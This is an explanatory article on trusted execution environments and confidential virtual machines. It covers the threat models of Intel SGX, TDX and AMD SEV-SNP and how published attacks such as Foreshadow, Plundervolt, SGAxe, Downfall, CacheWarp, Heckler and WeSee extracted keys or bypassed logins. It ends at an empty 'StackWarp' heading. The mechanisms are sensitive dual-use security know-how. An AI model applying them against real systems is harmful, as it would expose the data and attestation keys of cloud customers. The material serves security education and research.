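# Exploitable vulnerabilities in trusted execution environments and GPU confidential computing

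## What is a trusted execution environment, and what does it promise?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. It matters most in cloud computing, where customers run programs on another company's servers. On an ordinary server, the customer has to trust the cloud company completely. The hypervisor, the software that divides one physical server into several virtual machines, can read and change everything in a virtual machine's memory. So can an employee with administrator rights, or an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor. Cloud companies respond with background checks and access audits, but these don't limit what the hypervisor can do. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) calls such controls administrative rather than cryptographic.

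Ordinary encryption protects files on a disk and traffic on a network, but a server normally needs the plain data to search it, analyse it or train a model on it. Methods for computing directly on encrypted data are slow. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that with a TEE, the cloud company still runs the chip, but the processor vendor secures it and the customer controls the data.

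The usual industry definition comes from *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), by the Confidential Computing Consortium, a group of hardware vendors, cloud providers and software developers. Under this definition, a trusted execution environment (TEE) offers "a level of assurance" that outsiders, including the machine's owner, cannot view or alter data while a program is using it, or alter the program itself. Processors provide this assurance by combining isolation, memory encryption and attestation, which is a signed statement from the hardware about what code and firmware it is running.

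### One secret, from its owner to a server and back

Suppose a hospital wants to analyse patient records on a rented server, and the secret is the key that decrypts them. The server has an AMD processor with SEV-SNP, the current generation of AMD's technology for protecting virtual machines. The steps below follow Asad and colleagues' account.

The hospital first prepares an image of its virtual machine that contains no secrets, and calculates the image's measurement. This is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single byte. The hospital then gives the image to the cloud company. As the hypervisor loads the image, AMD's security processor, a separate processor on the same chip, hashes it page by page. Each hash covers the previous hash and the page's contents and address, so the same pages in a different order give a different final value. The security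 processor also generates a random encryption key for this virtual machine, which the hypervisor never receives.

To find out what actually started, the hospital sends a random number as a challenge. Software inside the virtual machine creates a new key pair for an encrypted connection and asks the security processor for an attestation report. The report has a 64-byte field for data of the requester's choice, which the software fills with a hash of its new public key and the hospital's number. The security processor adds the measurement and the firmware versions, then signs the whole report with an attestation key. It derives that key from the firmware versions and from secrets that AMD fused into the chip at manufacture, so a firmware update changes the key.

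The hospital checks that the report's signature traces back to AMD's certificates and that the measurement matches the one it calculated. It also checks that the firmware is not an old version with known vulnerabilities, that debugging is off, and that the report contains the hospital's own random number, which guards against someone replaying an old report. It sends the secret only after these checks pass. The encrypted connection ends inside the virtual machine, so the host (the machine's operator and the operator's software) carries the traffic but sees only ciphertext.

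Once the secret has arrived, memory encryption protects it outside the processor. The secret is unencrypted in the processor's registers and caches, because encrypting at every cache access would be far too slow. An engine in the memory controller encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. A hypervisor that reads the page holding the secret gets ciphertext. When the hypervisor interrupts the virtual machine, the hardware encrypts the register contents as well.

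Even when memory is encrypted, the hypervisor still decides which physical page backs each address in the virtual machine. It could therefore restore an old copy of a page, or make two addresses point to the same page, without reading the data. SEV-SNP counters this with the reverse map table, which records who owns each page of memory and at which address the page should appear. The hardware checks the table whenever the virtual machine accesses its private memory. When the hypervisor assigns a new page, the hardware marks it as unvalidated, and only the virtual machine can validate it. If the virtual machine finds an unvalidated page at an address it had already validated, the host has interfered and the virtual machine should shut down. Under the rule in the white paper that introduced the design (AMD, 2020), a virtual machine reading private memory gets either the value it last wrote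 or an error.

The results travel back the same way. The virtual machine encrypts them and places them in memory it shares with the host, and the host's network card sends them. The virtual machine must also encrypt anything it writes to disk, since SEV-SNP protects data only while it is in use.

### Enclaves and confidential virtual machines

The hospital's server is a confidential virtual machine, which means the hardware protects the whole virtual machine from its host. Intel's equivalent is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). An older form of TEE, Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), protects only an enclave, a region inside one program. The developer has to put the sensitive part of the program in the enclave and leave the rest outside. According to Unmitigated Risk, a blog on security engineering, SGX dates from 2015, began with desktop uses such as copy protection for films, and at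 first had 128 megabytes of protected memory. Intel dropped it from consumer processors in 2021 and kept it on servers. Confidential virtual machines run existing software without being split this way, and according to the Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026), they are now the most common form of TEE.

The designs differ in their trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. *SoK*, a 2024 survey of TEE designs by Li, Yang and colleagues, divides this base into a part from the manufacturer and a part from the software developer.

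| | Intel SGX | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected unit | Enclave inside one program | Whole virtual machine | Whole virtual machine |
| Manufacturer's part | Processor, its microcode and memory encryption; Intel's own service enclaves | Processor, including the security processor and its firmware | Processor; the TDX module, which manages the virtual machines; Intel's signed loader code; an SGX enclave |
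| Developer's part | Code in the enclave | Operating system and everything else in the virtual machine | Operating system and everything else in the virtual machine |
| Signer of attestations | An Intel enclave | The security processor | An Intel SGX enclave |

Li and colleagues are wary of favouring enclaves over virtual machines that contain an entire operating system just because a smaller trusted computing base should mean fewer bugs. Developers can write small operating systems for confidential virtual machines, and outsiders cannot really compare the manufacturers' parts of the base because most commercial TEEs are closed-source. The table also shows that TDX uses an SGX enclave to sign its attestations, so an attacker who extracts the attestation key from that enclave can forge attestations for TDX machines that do not exist.

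Intel and AMD also protect memory from tampering in different ways. Intel's white paper on TDX describes a 28-bit authentication code on each cache line, the small block in which a processor moves data to and from memory. If the code doesn't match, the processor terminates the virtual machine. AMD relies on the ownership checks in the reverse map table.

### What the vendors promise to withstand

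A threat model is the list of attackers and powers that a design is meant to withstand. For SEV and SEV-ES, the predecessors of SEV-SNP, AMD assumed that the hypervisor might have exploitable bugs but was not malicious. For SEV-SNP, AMD assumes that the BIOS (the firmware that starts the server), the hypervisor, device drivers, attached devices and all other virtual machines are malicious and may work together. Intel's threat model for TDX is nearly the same and explicitly treats the platform's administrator as untrusted.

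Neither company promises to prevent denial of service against the customer. A host that controls the power switch can always refuse to run a virtual machine, even an encrypted one. In *Confidential Computing*, Bertani et al. compare TDX and SEV with the equivalents from Arm and IBM and find the same exclusion in all four.

The comparison by Bertani et al. shows that all four also exclude architectural side channels. A side channel is information that leaks through timing, power use, memory access patterns or other by-products of computing. The Confidential Computing Consortium gives the example of a cryptographic routine that works through a secret number bit by bit, doubling a value for every bit and performing an extra addition whenever the bit is 1. Each 1 takes longer and draws more power, so someone who measures the power closely can work out the number without touching the memory that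 holds it. The programmer can prevent this by adding a dummy addition for every 0, and the vendors largely leave such fixes to programmers. When researchers showed in 2026 that a host could trace the memory accesses of a TDX machine, Intel pointed customers to its guidance on writing resistant software, and AMD classed the techniques as known and out of scope (*TDXRay*, 2026).

Physical attacks are more contentious. AMD claims protection against someone who removes memory chips and analyses them offline, but excludes attacks on the memory bus of a running machine. The Confidential Computing Consortium listed bus monitoring in 2022 among the basic physical attacks within its scope. Intel's white paper also goes further than AMD's, because it excludes replay of old memory contents but includes "capturing" and "modifying" memory contents among the attacks against which TDX is supposed to offer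 some defence. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that reads the traffic of current server memory through an interposer, a small circuit between a memory module and its slot. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced that AMD would not provide a mitigation, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated that such attacks are out of scope.

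Schneier objects that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves ought to guard against. Asad and colleagues accept the exclusion of physical attacks but acknowledge that it is odd. The company that houses the server usually also runs the hypervisor, so the customer trusts it with physical access to the server but not with the hypervisor. This arrangement suits a customer who fears a hacked hypervisor or a rogue administrator working remotely, but it offers much less to one who thinks the company itself wants the data.

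A TEE also does not protect customers from flaws in their own software. If the operating system inside the virtual machine has a bug, an attacker can exploit it as on any other computer. Attestation identifies the code that started but cannot show that it is secure, and the Confidential Computing Consortium warns that attestation will not detect an exploit after launch. Many customers check less than they could. A measurement often covers the virtual machine's image but not the applications that later run in it. By the consortium's definition, a customer who skips attestation is not doing confidential computing. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI concludes that the technology is not enough on its own to secure an entire system.

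AI companies can use TEEs to protect both their models' weights, which are valuable and easy to copy, and their users' data. With Apple's Private Cloud Compute, users' devices send requests only to servers whose attested software matches a public log. A design that Nvidia published in March 2026 combines a confidential virtual machine with the GPU's own protections and, according to Unmitigated Risk, keeps a model's weights encrypted until attestation succeeds. Some proposals for governing AI would also use attestation to prove to an outside party what a chip is or is not doing. The party under scrutiny may own the machine and be able to open the case, so leaving physical attacks out of the threat model is a bigger problem there than for a hospital renting a server.

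### Five levels of access

How much a flaw in a TEE matters depends on who is in a position to use it. Attackers fall into five levels:

1. Network only. The attacker can send traffic to the machine and has no account on it.
2. An ordinary program or a neighbouring tenant. The attacker runs code on the same machine without special rights, and can for instance time how shared caches behave.
3. Control of the operating system or hypervisor. The attacker can pause a protected program or virtual machine, rearrange its memory and choose when to interrupt it.
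4. Control of the boot firmware. The attacker can change how the hardware is set up before the hypervisor starts.
5. Physical access. The attacker can attach equipment to the machine or tamper with its power supply.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the standard scale for rating flaws, distinguishes less finely between attackers' positions. Rapid7 (2023), a security company, lists its four values as network, adjacent, local and physical. "Local" combines levels two to four, although SEV-SNP and TDX are designed specifically to withstand attackers at levels three and four. A separate field records the privileges an attack needs. Some attacks need two levels at once. For example, TEE.fail needs both the interposer and control of the operating system's kernel, according to the account that Schneier quotes.

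Researchers and journalists often describe attacks that need no physical tampering as "software-only", a term that is easy to misread as "remote". In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which exploits how AMD's processors route memory traffic during start-up and gives the attacker full access to the memory of a supposedly protected virtual machine. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes the flaw as software-only and identifies the attacker as a malicious cloud host, who already controls the boot firmware.

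*Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, by Reshetova and Bilbao, makes the same distinction for the Linux kernel, between a hostile host on the same physical machine and a remote network attacker. An administrator may work remotely, but has rights on the host that a stranger on the internet lacks. To get into the virtual machine, the stranger would first have to break into the host through another flaw and then use Fabricked, whereas on a server without a TEE, breaking into the host would be enough.

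## How did software break Intel SGX?

Intel built SGX to protect an enclave even from an attacker who controls the operating system. Researchers had attacked enclaves through side channels since SGX came out, but most of those attacks relied on weaknesses in the enclave's own code, which a careful programmer could remove. In 2018, researchers published the first of a series of attacks that worked even on flawless code and needed only software running on the machine. Most of these attacks read enclave data from the processor's caches and internal buffers, where it is unencrypted. A few misused the processor's power-management controls.

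### How discarded work leaves a trace

A processor works much faster than memory can deliver data, so it runs later instructions while it waits, sometimes before it has finished checking whether an earlier one was allowed. If the check fails, the processor discards the results before the program receives them. Researchers call this discarded work transient execution.

If the transient instructions loaded something from memory, a copy stays in the cache even after the processor discards their results, and the next read of the same address is noticeably faster. A program that times its own reads can therefore work out which address the transient instructions used.

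*Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how an attacker can use this to read secrets. The attacker sets aside 256 slots of memory, one for each value a byte can have, and clears them all from the cache. The transient instructions read the secret byte and use it to choose which slot to load. If the byte is 83, they load slot 83. The processor then discards the byte, but slot 83 is still in the cache, so it loads faster than the others when the attacker times all 256.

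In January 2018 researchers published Meltdown, which read the operating system's memory in this way from an ordinary program. Meltdown did not work on enclaves, because when a program outside an enclave tries to read enclave memory, the processor returns a dummy value instead of raising an error, and the transient instructions get the same dummy value.

### Foreshadow

Two teams independently found a way around the dummy value and reported it to Intel that same month (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018, *Foreshadow*). They made the attack public in August.

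Foreshadow exploits how a processor translates a program's virtual addresses into physical ones, using page tables that the operating system maintains. Each page table entry has a bit that marks whether the page is in memory. The attacker clears that bit for the enclave page they want to read, so the translation fails and the processor prepares to raise an error. SGX normally substitutes a dummy value when code outside an enclave reads its memory, but only after a successful translation, so it doesn't make the substitution here.

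The failed access should have returned no data, but on the affected processors, the circuit that loads data still took the physical address from the invalid entry and looked it up in the level-1 (L1) data cache. This cache is nearest the core and holds unencrypted data. If the enclave's data was there, the circuit passed it to the next instructions, which loaded one of the 256 slots before the processor discarded those instructions.

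The attack could read only data already in L1, but an attacker who controlled the operating system could put any enclave page there. SGX's protected memory was small, so Intel let the operating system move encrypted enclave pages out to ordinary memory and back. Van Bulck and colleagues noticed that the instruction for bringing a page back decrypts the whole page into L1. They could read an entire enclave by bringing in its pages one after another, without the enclave running any code. They also carried out the basic attack from a program without administrator rights.

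SgxPectre, another attack from 2018, had also stolen keys from Intel's enclaves, but it depended on certain patterns in the enclave's code that programmers could in theory remove. Enclave developers could not stop Foreshadow by changing their code.

While investigating the report, Intel's engineers found that a malicious virtual machine could use the same mechanism to read other tenants' data from the L1 cache, even if no one on the server used enclaves.

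### Why one stolen key endangered every SGX machine

An Intel enclave called the quoting enclave signs SGX attestations with the machine's attestation key. It keeps this key on disk, encrypted with a sealing key that the processor derives for that enclave from a secret inside the chip. Intel's specialists wrote the enclave carefully. It erases sensitive data as soon as it can, and nobody had found an obvious security flaw in it.

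Van Bulck and colleagues used Foreshadow to read the sealing key, then used it to decrypt the attestation key. This let them forge signed statements that any enclave they chose was running on a genuine Intel processor, and Intel's attestation service accepted the forgeries.

An attestation key is more useful to an attacker than one customer's secret, because the attacker can use it to trick other customers into sending theirs. Suppose the hospital from the earlier example uses an enclave. An attacker with a stolen attestation key can run an ordinary program that poses as the enclave, passes every check and receives the hospital's decryption key. The attacker does not have to break into any enclave, and can also send back invented results.

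Intel made this worse by designing attestation, for privacy, so that nobody could trace a machine by its signatures. A hospital therefore could not tell which machine's key had signed a statement. Until Intel revoked a stolen key, an attacker could use it to attest to any number of fake enclaves anywhere in the world. Van Bulck and colleagues concluded that the leak of one key puts the whole SGX ecosystem in doubt.

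An attacker with an enclave's sealing key could also decrypt the enclave's stored files, change them and encrypt them again, and the enclave could not detect the change.

### Plundervolt

Foreshadow read data it should not have been able to reach. Plundervolt, which researchers from Birmingham, Graz and Leuven disclosed in December 2019, instead caused errors in an enclave's calculations. This is called fault injection, which for decades people did mainly with physical access to the chip, for example by disturbing its power supply, overheating it or shining a laser on it.

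Software had already caused hardware faults in a few cases. Rowhammer flips bits in memory chips by rapidly accessing neighbouring cells, but SGX checks its memory for changes and halts the machine if it finds any. In 2017, researchers extracted keys from the TEE of an Arm phone chip by changing the chip's clock speed. It was not yet known whether a similar attack would work on Intel's processors.

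Processors adjust their voltage all the time to save energy. Murdock, Oswald and colleagues, in *Plundervolt*, give the relation as

P ∝ f · V²

where P is the power that the circuits use for switching, f the clock frequency and V the voltage. Lowering the voltage by a tenth therefore saves nearly a fifth of that power. But each frequency needs a minimum voltage, and below it some circuits do not finish their work in time. Intel's processors had an undocumented control with which the operating system could lower the voltage, and hobbyists used it to keep their laptops cool. In SGX's threat model the operating system belongs to the attacker.

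The researchers briefly lowered the voltage by 100 to 260 millivolts, depending on the chip, its speed and its temperature. Smaller drops had no effect, and larger ones crashed the machine. Even chips with the same model number differed: one stayed stable down to about 250 millivolts below normal, while others crashed at around 160. Additions and subtractions never went wrong, but multiplications and the processor's built-in instructions for AES, the most widely used cipher, did. Multiplications probably failed because they pass through a longer chain of circuits. SGX's memory protection didn't catch these errors because they arose inside the core, and the processor then encrypted and authenticated the wrong results like any others.

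Murdock and colleagues took a couple of minutes to flip one bit in an AES calculation and recover the full 128-bit key. They encrypted the same text with and without the error and compared the results, which left an average of about 2³² possibilities, few enough for an ordinary computer to try. Recovering a 2048-bit RSA key took one faulty signature and almost no computation.

### An RSA key from one wrong signature

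An RSA public key consists of an exponent e and a number n, the product of two secret primes p and q. The key's owner uses a secret exponent d to sign a message m by calculating s = mᵈ mod n, the remainder when mᵈ is divided by n. Anyone can check the signature by confirming that sᵉ mod n equals m. Anyone who knows p and q can work out d, so the key is secure only if nobody can factor n.

Calculating with a very large n is slow. Most software therefore does the calculation twice with smaller numbers, once modulo p and once modulo q, and combines the two results into one signature. This is about four times as fast.

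For example, if the primes are 11 and 13, then n = 143. With e = 7 and the message 5, the half of the signature computed modulo 11 is 4 and the half computed modulo 13 is 8. The correct signature is 125, the only number from 0 to 142 that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 11 and 8 when divided by 13. If the voltage drops during the second half and the processor gets 9 instead of 8, the combined signature is 48.

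Both 125 and 48 leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 11. Their difference must therefore be a multiple of 11, and because of the error it is not a multiple of 13. The greatest common divisor of the difference and n exposes the prime:

gcd(125 − 48, 143) = gcd(77, 143) = 11

Dividing 143 by 11 gives 13, so the attacker has both primes. Nobody knows a fast way to factor a 2048-bit number on an ordinary computer, but finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers that size takes a fraction of a second.

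The attacker doesn't need the correct signature. Checking the faulty signature with the public key gives 48⁷ mod 143 = 126 instead of the message, 5. Then gcd(126 − 5, 143) = gcd(121, 143) = 11, the same prime as before.

The trick fails if both halves are wrong. This seems to have happened in the researchers' first attempt, when they kept the voltage low for the whole calculation. They succeeded once they lowered it for only part of the calculation. Software can also block the trick by checking each signature before releasing it, as some cryptographic libraries already did. Intel's enclave library did not receive the public key when it signed, so Intel might have had to change the library's interface to add the check.

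Protecting the cryptography would not have been enough, because programs also use multiplication for routine tasks such as finding where an item in a list sits in memory. Murdock and colleagues built an enclave that looked up whether a program's author was on an approved list. Usually within 100 attempts, they caused a faulty multiplication that sent the lookup to memory outside the enclave, where they had placed a false entry. The list needed about 530,000 entries for this to work reliably, which makes the demonstration somewhat artificial. But even a minimal enclave built with Intel's tools contained 23 multiplications in its supporting code, and one built with Microsoft's tools had 203.

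Intel responded with updates that, according to The Hacker News (2019), lock the voltage to its default settings. Machines running trusted enclaves can no longer use the voltage control to save power. Murdock and colleagues had recommended this step but doubted that it fixed the underlying problem, because processors might have other power controls that nobody had examined.

### An energy meter and a management controller

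PLATYPUS, from November 2020, attacked SGX by reading the energy meter built into Intel's processors. Linux let ordinary programs read this meter. Energy use varies slightly with the instructions a processor runs and the data it handles. By averaging a large number of readings, PLATYPUS recovered AES keys from an enclave without administrator rights. With control of the operating system, it also recovered RSA keys.

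Linux developers then restricted the power meter to administrators. This did not protect SGX, where the attacker may be the administrator, so Intel also changed the processor's microcode (its updatable internal software) to make the readings less revealing. Cybernetica's *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX* (2025) uses PLATYPUS as its representative example of power side channels.

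PMFault (2023) confirmed doubts about Intel's fix for Plundervolt, which had locked Intel's own voltage control. Many server motherboards carry a management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators run the server remotely. On some Supermicro boards, this controller could send commands to the chip that supplies the processor's voltage. An attacker with administrator rights on the server could exploit weaknesses in the controller to lower the voltage and cause errors in an enclave, despite Intel's lock. Raising the voltage could permanently destroy the processor.

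A microcode update cannot fix a flaw in the motherboard, so the board's maker has to secure the management controller or cut its connection to the voltage supply. Management controllers often have their own network connection, so weaknesses in them can be more serious than the need for administrator rights suggests.

Someone with physical access can also bypass the controller. Murdock and colleagues noticed that the signals between the processor and its voltage supply seemed to lack authentication, and researchers later reproduced Plundervolt by connecting to the wires that carry those signals.

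### New leaks after each repair

After Foreshadow, Intel updated its processors to clear the L1 cache whenever they left an enclave. In 2019, several teams showed that processors also leaked data in a similar way from the small buffers that hold it as it moves between caches. Intel then recommended that operating systems overwrite these buffers.

In *CacheOut*, van Schaik, Minkin and colleagues (2020) bypassed this defence. An attacker could wait until the operating system had overwritten the buffers, then force the victim's data out of L1 into one of them and read it there. In June 2020 they applied the method to SGX under the name SGAxe and extracted attestation keys from a fully updated machine that Intel rated as trusted. As a demonstration, they set up a Twitter account that would sign an attestation for anyone who asked, even someone without an SGX machine.

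The underlying flaw is rated medium severity, at 6.5 out of 10, although it let an attacker forge the proof on which every remote user of SGX relied. Van Schaik and colleagues knew of no criminal use, but said that neither CacheOut nor SGAxe leaves traces in ordinary log files. CrossTalk, which another team released at the same time, leaked data between processor cores, including the random numbers that enclaves use in cryptography.

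By 2022 Intel was selling processors with hardware defenses against leaks of this type. In *ÆPIC Leak*, Borrello, Kogler and colleagues (2022) found a different kind of bug in these newer chips. They had sorted known processor flaws into the categories that programmers use for software bugs, and noticed that nobody had reported a processor that simply returned leftover data because it had failed to clear a storage location. They found such a case by scanning the addresses that software uses to communicate with devices, which took three to four hours per machine.

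The faulty addresses belonged to the interrupt controller, which handles the signals that interrupt a processor's current work. Its settings fill only part of the address range reserved for them. When software read the unused addresses, the processor returned old data from a queue between its second- and third-level caches. The attacker did not have to time anything or rely on transient execution.

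Only the operating system can read these addresses, so most computers were safe, but this restriction did not protect SGX. Borrello and colleagues moved enclave pages in and out of protected memory, as in Foreshadow, to push their contents through the queue. They could read only 37.5 percent of a page this way, but they obtained more secrets from the register contents that the processor saves when it interrupts an enclave. They recovered an AES key in 94 of 100 trials, taking 1.35 seconds on average, and a 1024-bit RSA key in 72 of 100 trials, taking about 82 seconds. They also extracted the attestation key from Intel's quoting enclave.

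Downfall followed in August 2023. Moghimi (2023) traced it to gather, an instruction that collects values scattered across memory in a single step. Gather uses an internal buffer that all programs on the core share, and during transient execution it could leak data another program had left there. The affected processors dated back to 2014. An ordinary program could use the flaw to steal an AES key from a neighbouring virtual machine in under ten seconds.

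To attack SGX, Moghimi also took control of the operating system, and used a machine in what Intel considered its most secure configuration, with the latest microcode and with hyperthreading, which lets two programs share a core, turned off. Moghimi repeatedly interrupted an enclave while its registers held the sealing key. Each interruption made the processor save and restore the registers, which sent the key through the leaky buffer. The attack took ten seconds for each quarter of the key, and sometimes Moghimi had to repeat it. An attacker who has the quoting enclave's sealing key can then decrypt the attestation key, as Foreshadow had shown.

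Automated testing could have found Downfall earlier. A tool for finding such leaks already existed, but it never generated the gather instruction. When Moghimi added that instruction, the tool found the flaw too.

### What the fixes cost, and SGX in 2026

| Attack | Access needed against an enclave | Main fix |
|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow (2018) | An ordinary program; control of the operating system to read everything | Clear L1 on leaving an enclave and turn off hyperthreading; later, redesigned chips |
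| Plundervolt (2019) | Control of the operating system | Disable the voltage control |
| SGAxe (2020) | Control of the operating system | Microcode update |
| PLATYPUS (2020) | An ordinary program for AES keys; control of the operating system for RSA keys | Restrict the energy meter and make it less revealing |
| ÆPIC Leak (2022) | Control of the operating system | Microcode update, or a newer mode of the interrupt controller |
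| Downfall (2023) | Control of the operating system | Microcode update that blocks the transient results of gather |
| PMFault (2023) | Administrator rights, and a vulnerable motherboard | Secure the management controller |

None of these attacks works for someone who can only send network traffic to the server, but an intruder who remotely breaks into the operating system could use most of them. Murdock and colleagues said that Plundervolt needs no physical access. The attacks removed the extra protection SGX was supposed to give against such an intruder.

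Installing an update does not invalidate attestation keys that have already leaked. Intel therefore also raises the security version number, a counter that attestations include, and issues new keys to updated machines, a procedure it calls trusted computing base recovery. Verifiers can then distinguish updated machines from vulnerable ones and refuse the old keys. The Hacker News (2020) reported that a microcode update already covered the flaw behind SGAxe, but without this procedure, keys that attackers had copied earlier would have stayed valid.

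Recovery depends on everyone updating promptly, and they often did not. Genkin and Garman cite a flaw that was disclosed in August 2022, but whose patch only began to be enforced in March and April 2023. The makers of PowerDVD, a film player, accepted outdated machines to avoid inconveniencing their customers, and *How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes extracting attestation keys from one such machine.

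The repairs also slowed computers down. Turning off hyperthreading gives up a 30 percent gain in speed, by the figure Moghimi cites. According to Intel, the fix for Downfall can slow some workloads by up to 50 percent. The slowdown depends on how heavily a program uses gather, but Moghimi advises keeping the fix on even for programs that never use it. Processors use the same registers for routine tasks such as copying memory, so those programs' data can still leak to an attacker who does use gather.

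Borrello and colleagues thought that Intel's removal of SGX from consumer processors would prevent widespread attacks on personal computers. The removal did not make attestation safe, because an attacker needs only one vulnerable server to extract a key. In 2025 researchers also obtained SGX attestation keys with equipment attached to the memory bus.

In 2026 SGX remains on servers, where TDX still depends on it for attestation. Borrello and colleagues warned in 2022 that a leak of SGX keys might undermine TDX too.

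## How can a hostile host attack a running confidential virtual machine?

The host's hypervisor decides when a confidential virtual machine runs, which physical memory it uses, when to interrupt it and what else runs on the same processor core. AMD has redesigned its technology twice to limit how a hostile hypervisor can use these powers, and researchers have found new attacks on each version. All the attacks in this section require control of the hypervisor, the third of the five levels of access, but not physical access.

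### SEV and SEVered

The first version of AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) encrypted each virtual machine's memory with its own key. The hypervisor could still read and change a virtual machine's registers whenever the virtual machine paused. The hypervisor also controlled the table that translates the virtual machine's addresses into physical ones.

*Security Analysis of Encrypted Virtual Machines* (2016) identified both weaknesses from AMD's documents, before any SEV processor was available. It also warned that protecting the registers would not be enough, because a hypervisor could still mount a replay attack by controlling the translation table and injecting interrupts.

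*SEVered* (Morbitzer, Huber and colleagues, 2018) showed that a hypervisor can use the table to read everything in a virtual machine's memory. Suppose the hospital's virtual machine runs a web server. The hypervisor requests a web page and works out which physical memory holds it. It then changes the table so that the memory address the server uses for the page leads to another part of the virtual machine's memory, and requests the page again. The processor decrypts that memory with the virtual machine's own key, and the web server sends it out as if it were the page. By repeating this, the hypervisor can copy the whole memory without breaking the encryption.

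Morbitzer and colleagues tested the attack on an SEV server of the time. It worked through web servers and servers for SSH, the standard tool for logging in remotely, even when the virtual machine was under high load.

"SEVered" treated the hypervisor as possibly malicious, whereas AMD's threat model for SEV covered only a buggy one. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because an intruder who exploits a bug can make the hypervisor malicious. AMD eventually blocked the SEVered attack with the reverse map table in SEV-SNP.

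### SEV-ES and CipherLeaks

Before SEV-SNP, AMD introduced SEV-ES (Encrypted State) to protect the registers. Whenever the virtual machine pauses, the processor encrypts its registers into a save area in memory and keeps a checksum where the hypervisor cannot reach it. If the hypervisor changes the save area, the checksum no longer matches and the processor raises an error.

AMD's memory encryption leaked information. The processors encrypt memory in 16-byte blocks, and the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. The hypervisor could therefore see when a block changed and when an earlier value came back, even though it could not decrypt the block.

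CipherLeaks, from 2021, used this to steal cryptographic keys. Suppose a program works through a secret key bit by bit and holds the current bit in a register. The hypervisor pauses the virtual machine at each bit and looks at the encrypted register. If it sees the ciphertexts A, B, B, A, the four bits are either 0110 or 1001, and the attacker can try both.

Programmers normally protect keys with constant-time code, which takes the same time and uses the same memory addresses whatever the key is. This doesn't help here, because the values still change. CipherLeaks recovered private keys from constant-time code in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library.

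AMD changed the encryption of the save area in SEV-SNP so that repeated register values no longer give repeated ciphertexts. *CacheWarp*, by Zhang, Gerlach and colleagues, reports that repeated values in the rest of memory still gave repeated ciphertexts, which the hypervisor could read. AMD now has an optional feature, ciphertext hiding, that stops the hypervisor from reading the ciphertext. Intel's TDX avoids the problem by returning a fixed pattern whenever the host tries to read a virtual machine's private memory.

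### SEV-SNP and CacheWarp

SEV-SNP added integrity protection, so a virtual machine should either read the value it last wrote or get an error. CacheWarp, disclosed in 2023, made virtual machines read older values without an error.

When a program writes a value, the processor first stores it in the cache and copies it to memory later. AMD's processors have an instruction that empties the cache without copying anything to memory. By default, the processor replaces it with a safer instruction that saves the data first, but the hypervisor can turn this replacement off. In the CacheWarp attack, the hypervisor does this and then empties the cache at the right moment, so the virtual machine loses its latest writes and reads the old values from memory. The reverse map table does not detect the attack, because the hypervisor has neither written to a page nor moved one. CacheWarp does not work on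 Intel's processors because they disable the instruction when SGX is active.

The attacker has to discard one particular write and keep the others, since losing unrelated data can crash the virtual machine. The hypervisor interrupts the virtual machine at a chosen instruction and saves the unrelated data before it empties the cache. To find the right instruction, it can use single-stepping, in which it sets a timer so that the virtual machine executes only one instruction before the next interruption. Zhang and colleagues took 10,000 single steps on a machine with SEV-ES, and the virtual machine never executed two instructions in one step. The timer fired too early 1,951 times, but then the virtual machine made no progress and the hypervisor could try again.

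They demonstrated three attacks:

- They discarded a write while a program was making an RSA signature. The faulty signature revealed the private key through the same calculation as in Plundervolt. The whole attack took less than six seconds, and it succeeded 90 percent of the time even without single-stepping.
- They logged in to a virtual machine over SSH without a password.
- They turned an ordinary user of the virtual machine into an administrator through sudo, the program that grants administrator rights on Linux.

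The login attack exploited how programs store return addresses. When a program calls a function, it saves the address to return to afterwards, often in the same memory location it used for an earlier call. If the attacker discards this write, the earlier address remains. The function then returns to the point after the earlier call, where the program uses the result as if the earlier function had produced it.

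Zhang and colleagues used an EPYC 7252 processor for SEV-ES and the EPYC 7313P and 7443 for SEV-SNP. They developed the attacks on SEV-ES, where single-stepping was easier, and repeated only the RSA attack on SEV-SNP. AMD fixed the flaw for SEV-SNP on its third-generation EPYC processors with new microcode and firmware.

### Heckler and WeSee

A virtual machine needs its hypervisor to deliver interrupts, for example when a network packet arrives. In April 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich published two attacks that used false interrupts.

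*Heckler* (2024) exploited interrupts whose handlers change a program's registers. Linux, for instance, had an interrupt that old 32-bit programs used to request services from the operating system, and its handler left a result in a register. If the hypervisor triggered this interrupt just after a password check, the handler could overwrite the outcome of the check. The researchers used this to bypass authentication in SSH and sudo on both SEV-SNP and TDX.

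Some operations inside a virtual machine need the hypervisor's help, and AMD added an exception to handle them. When the processor raises this exception, a handler in the virtual machine copies the necessary data to the hypervisor and copies the reply back. In *WeSee*, Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues (2024) had the hypervisor raise the exception when the virtual machine had not asked for anything. The handler copied data anyway, which let the hypervisor read and change the virtual machine's memory and registers. On SEV-SNP, they used this to steal the keys for a web server's encrypted connections, change firewall rules and open a command line with full administrator rights.

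Intel and AMD regarded Heckler as a flaw in the virtual machine's operating system that Linux's developers could fix. The developers turned off support for 32-bit programs by default in SEV and TDX virtual machines. For WeSee, they made the exception handler check that the interrupted instruction could have caused the exception. Updating the host was not enough, so customers had to update their own virtual machines.

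### StackWarp

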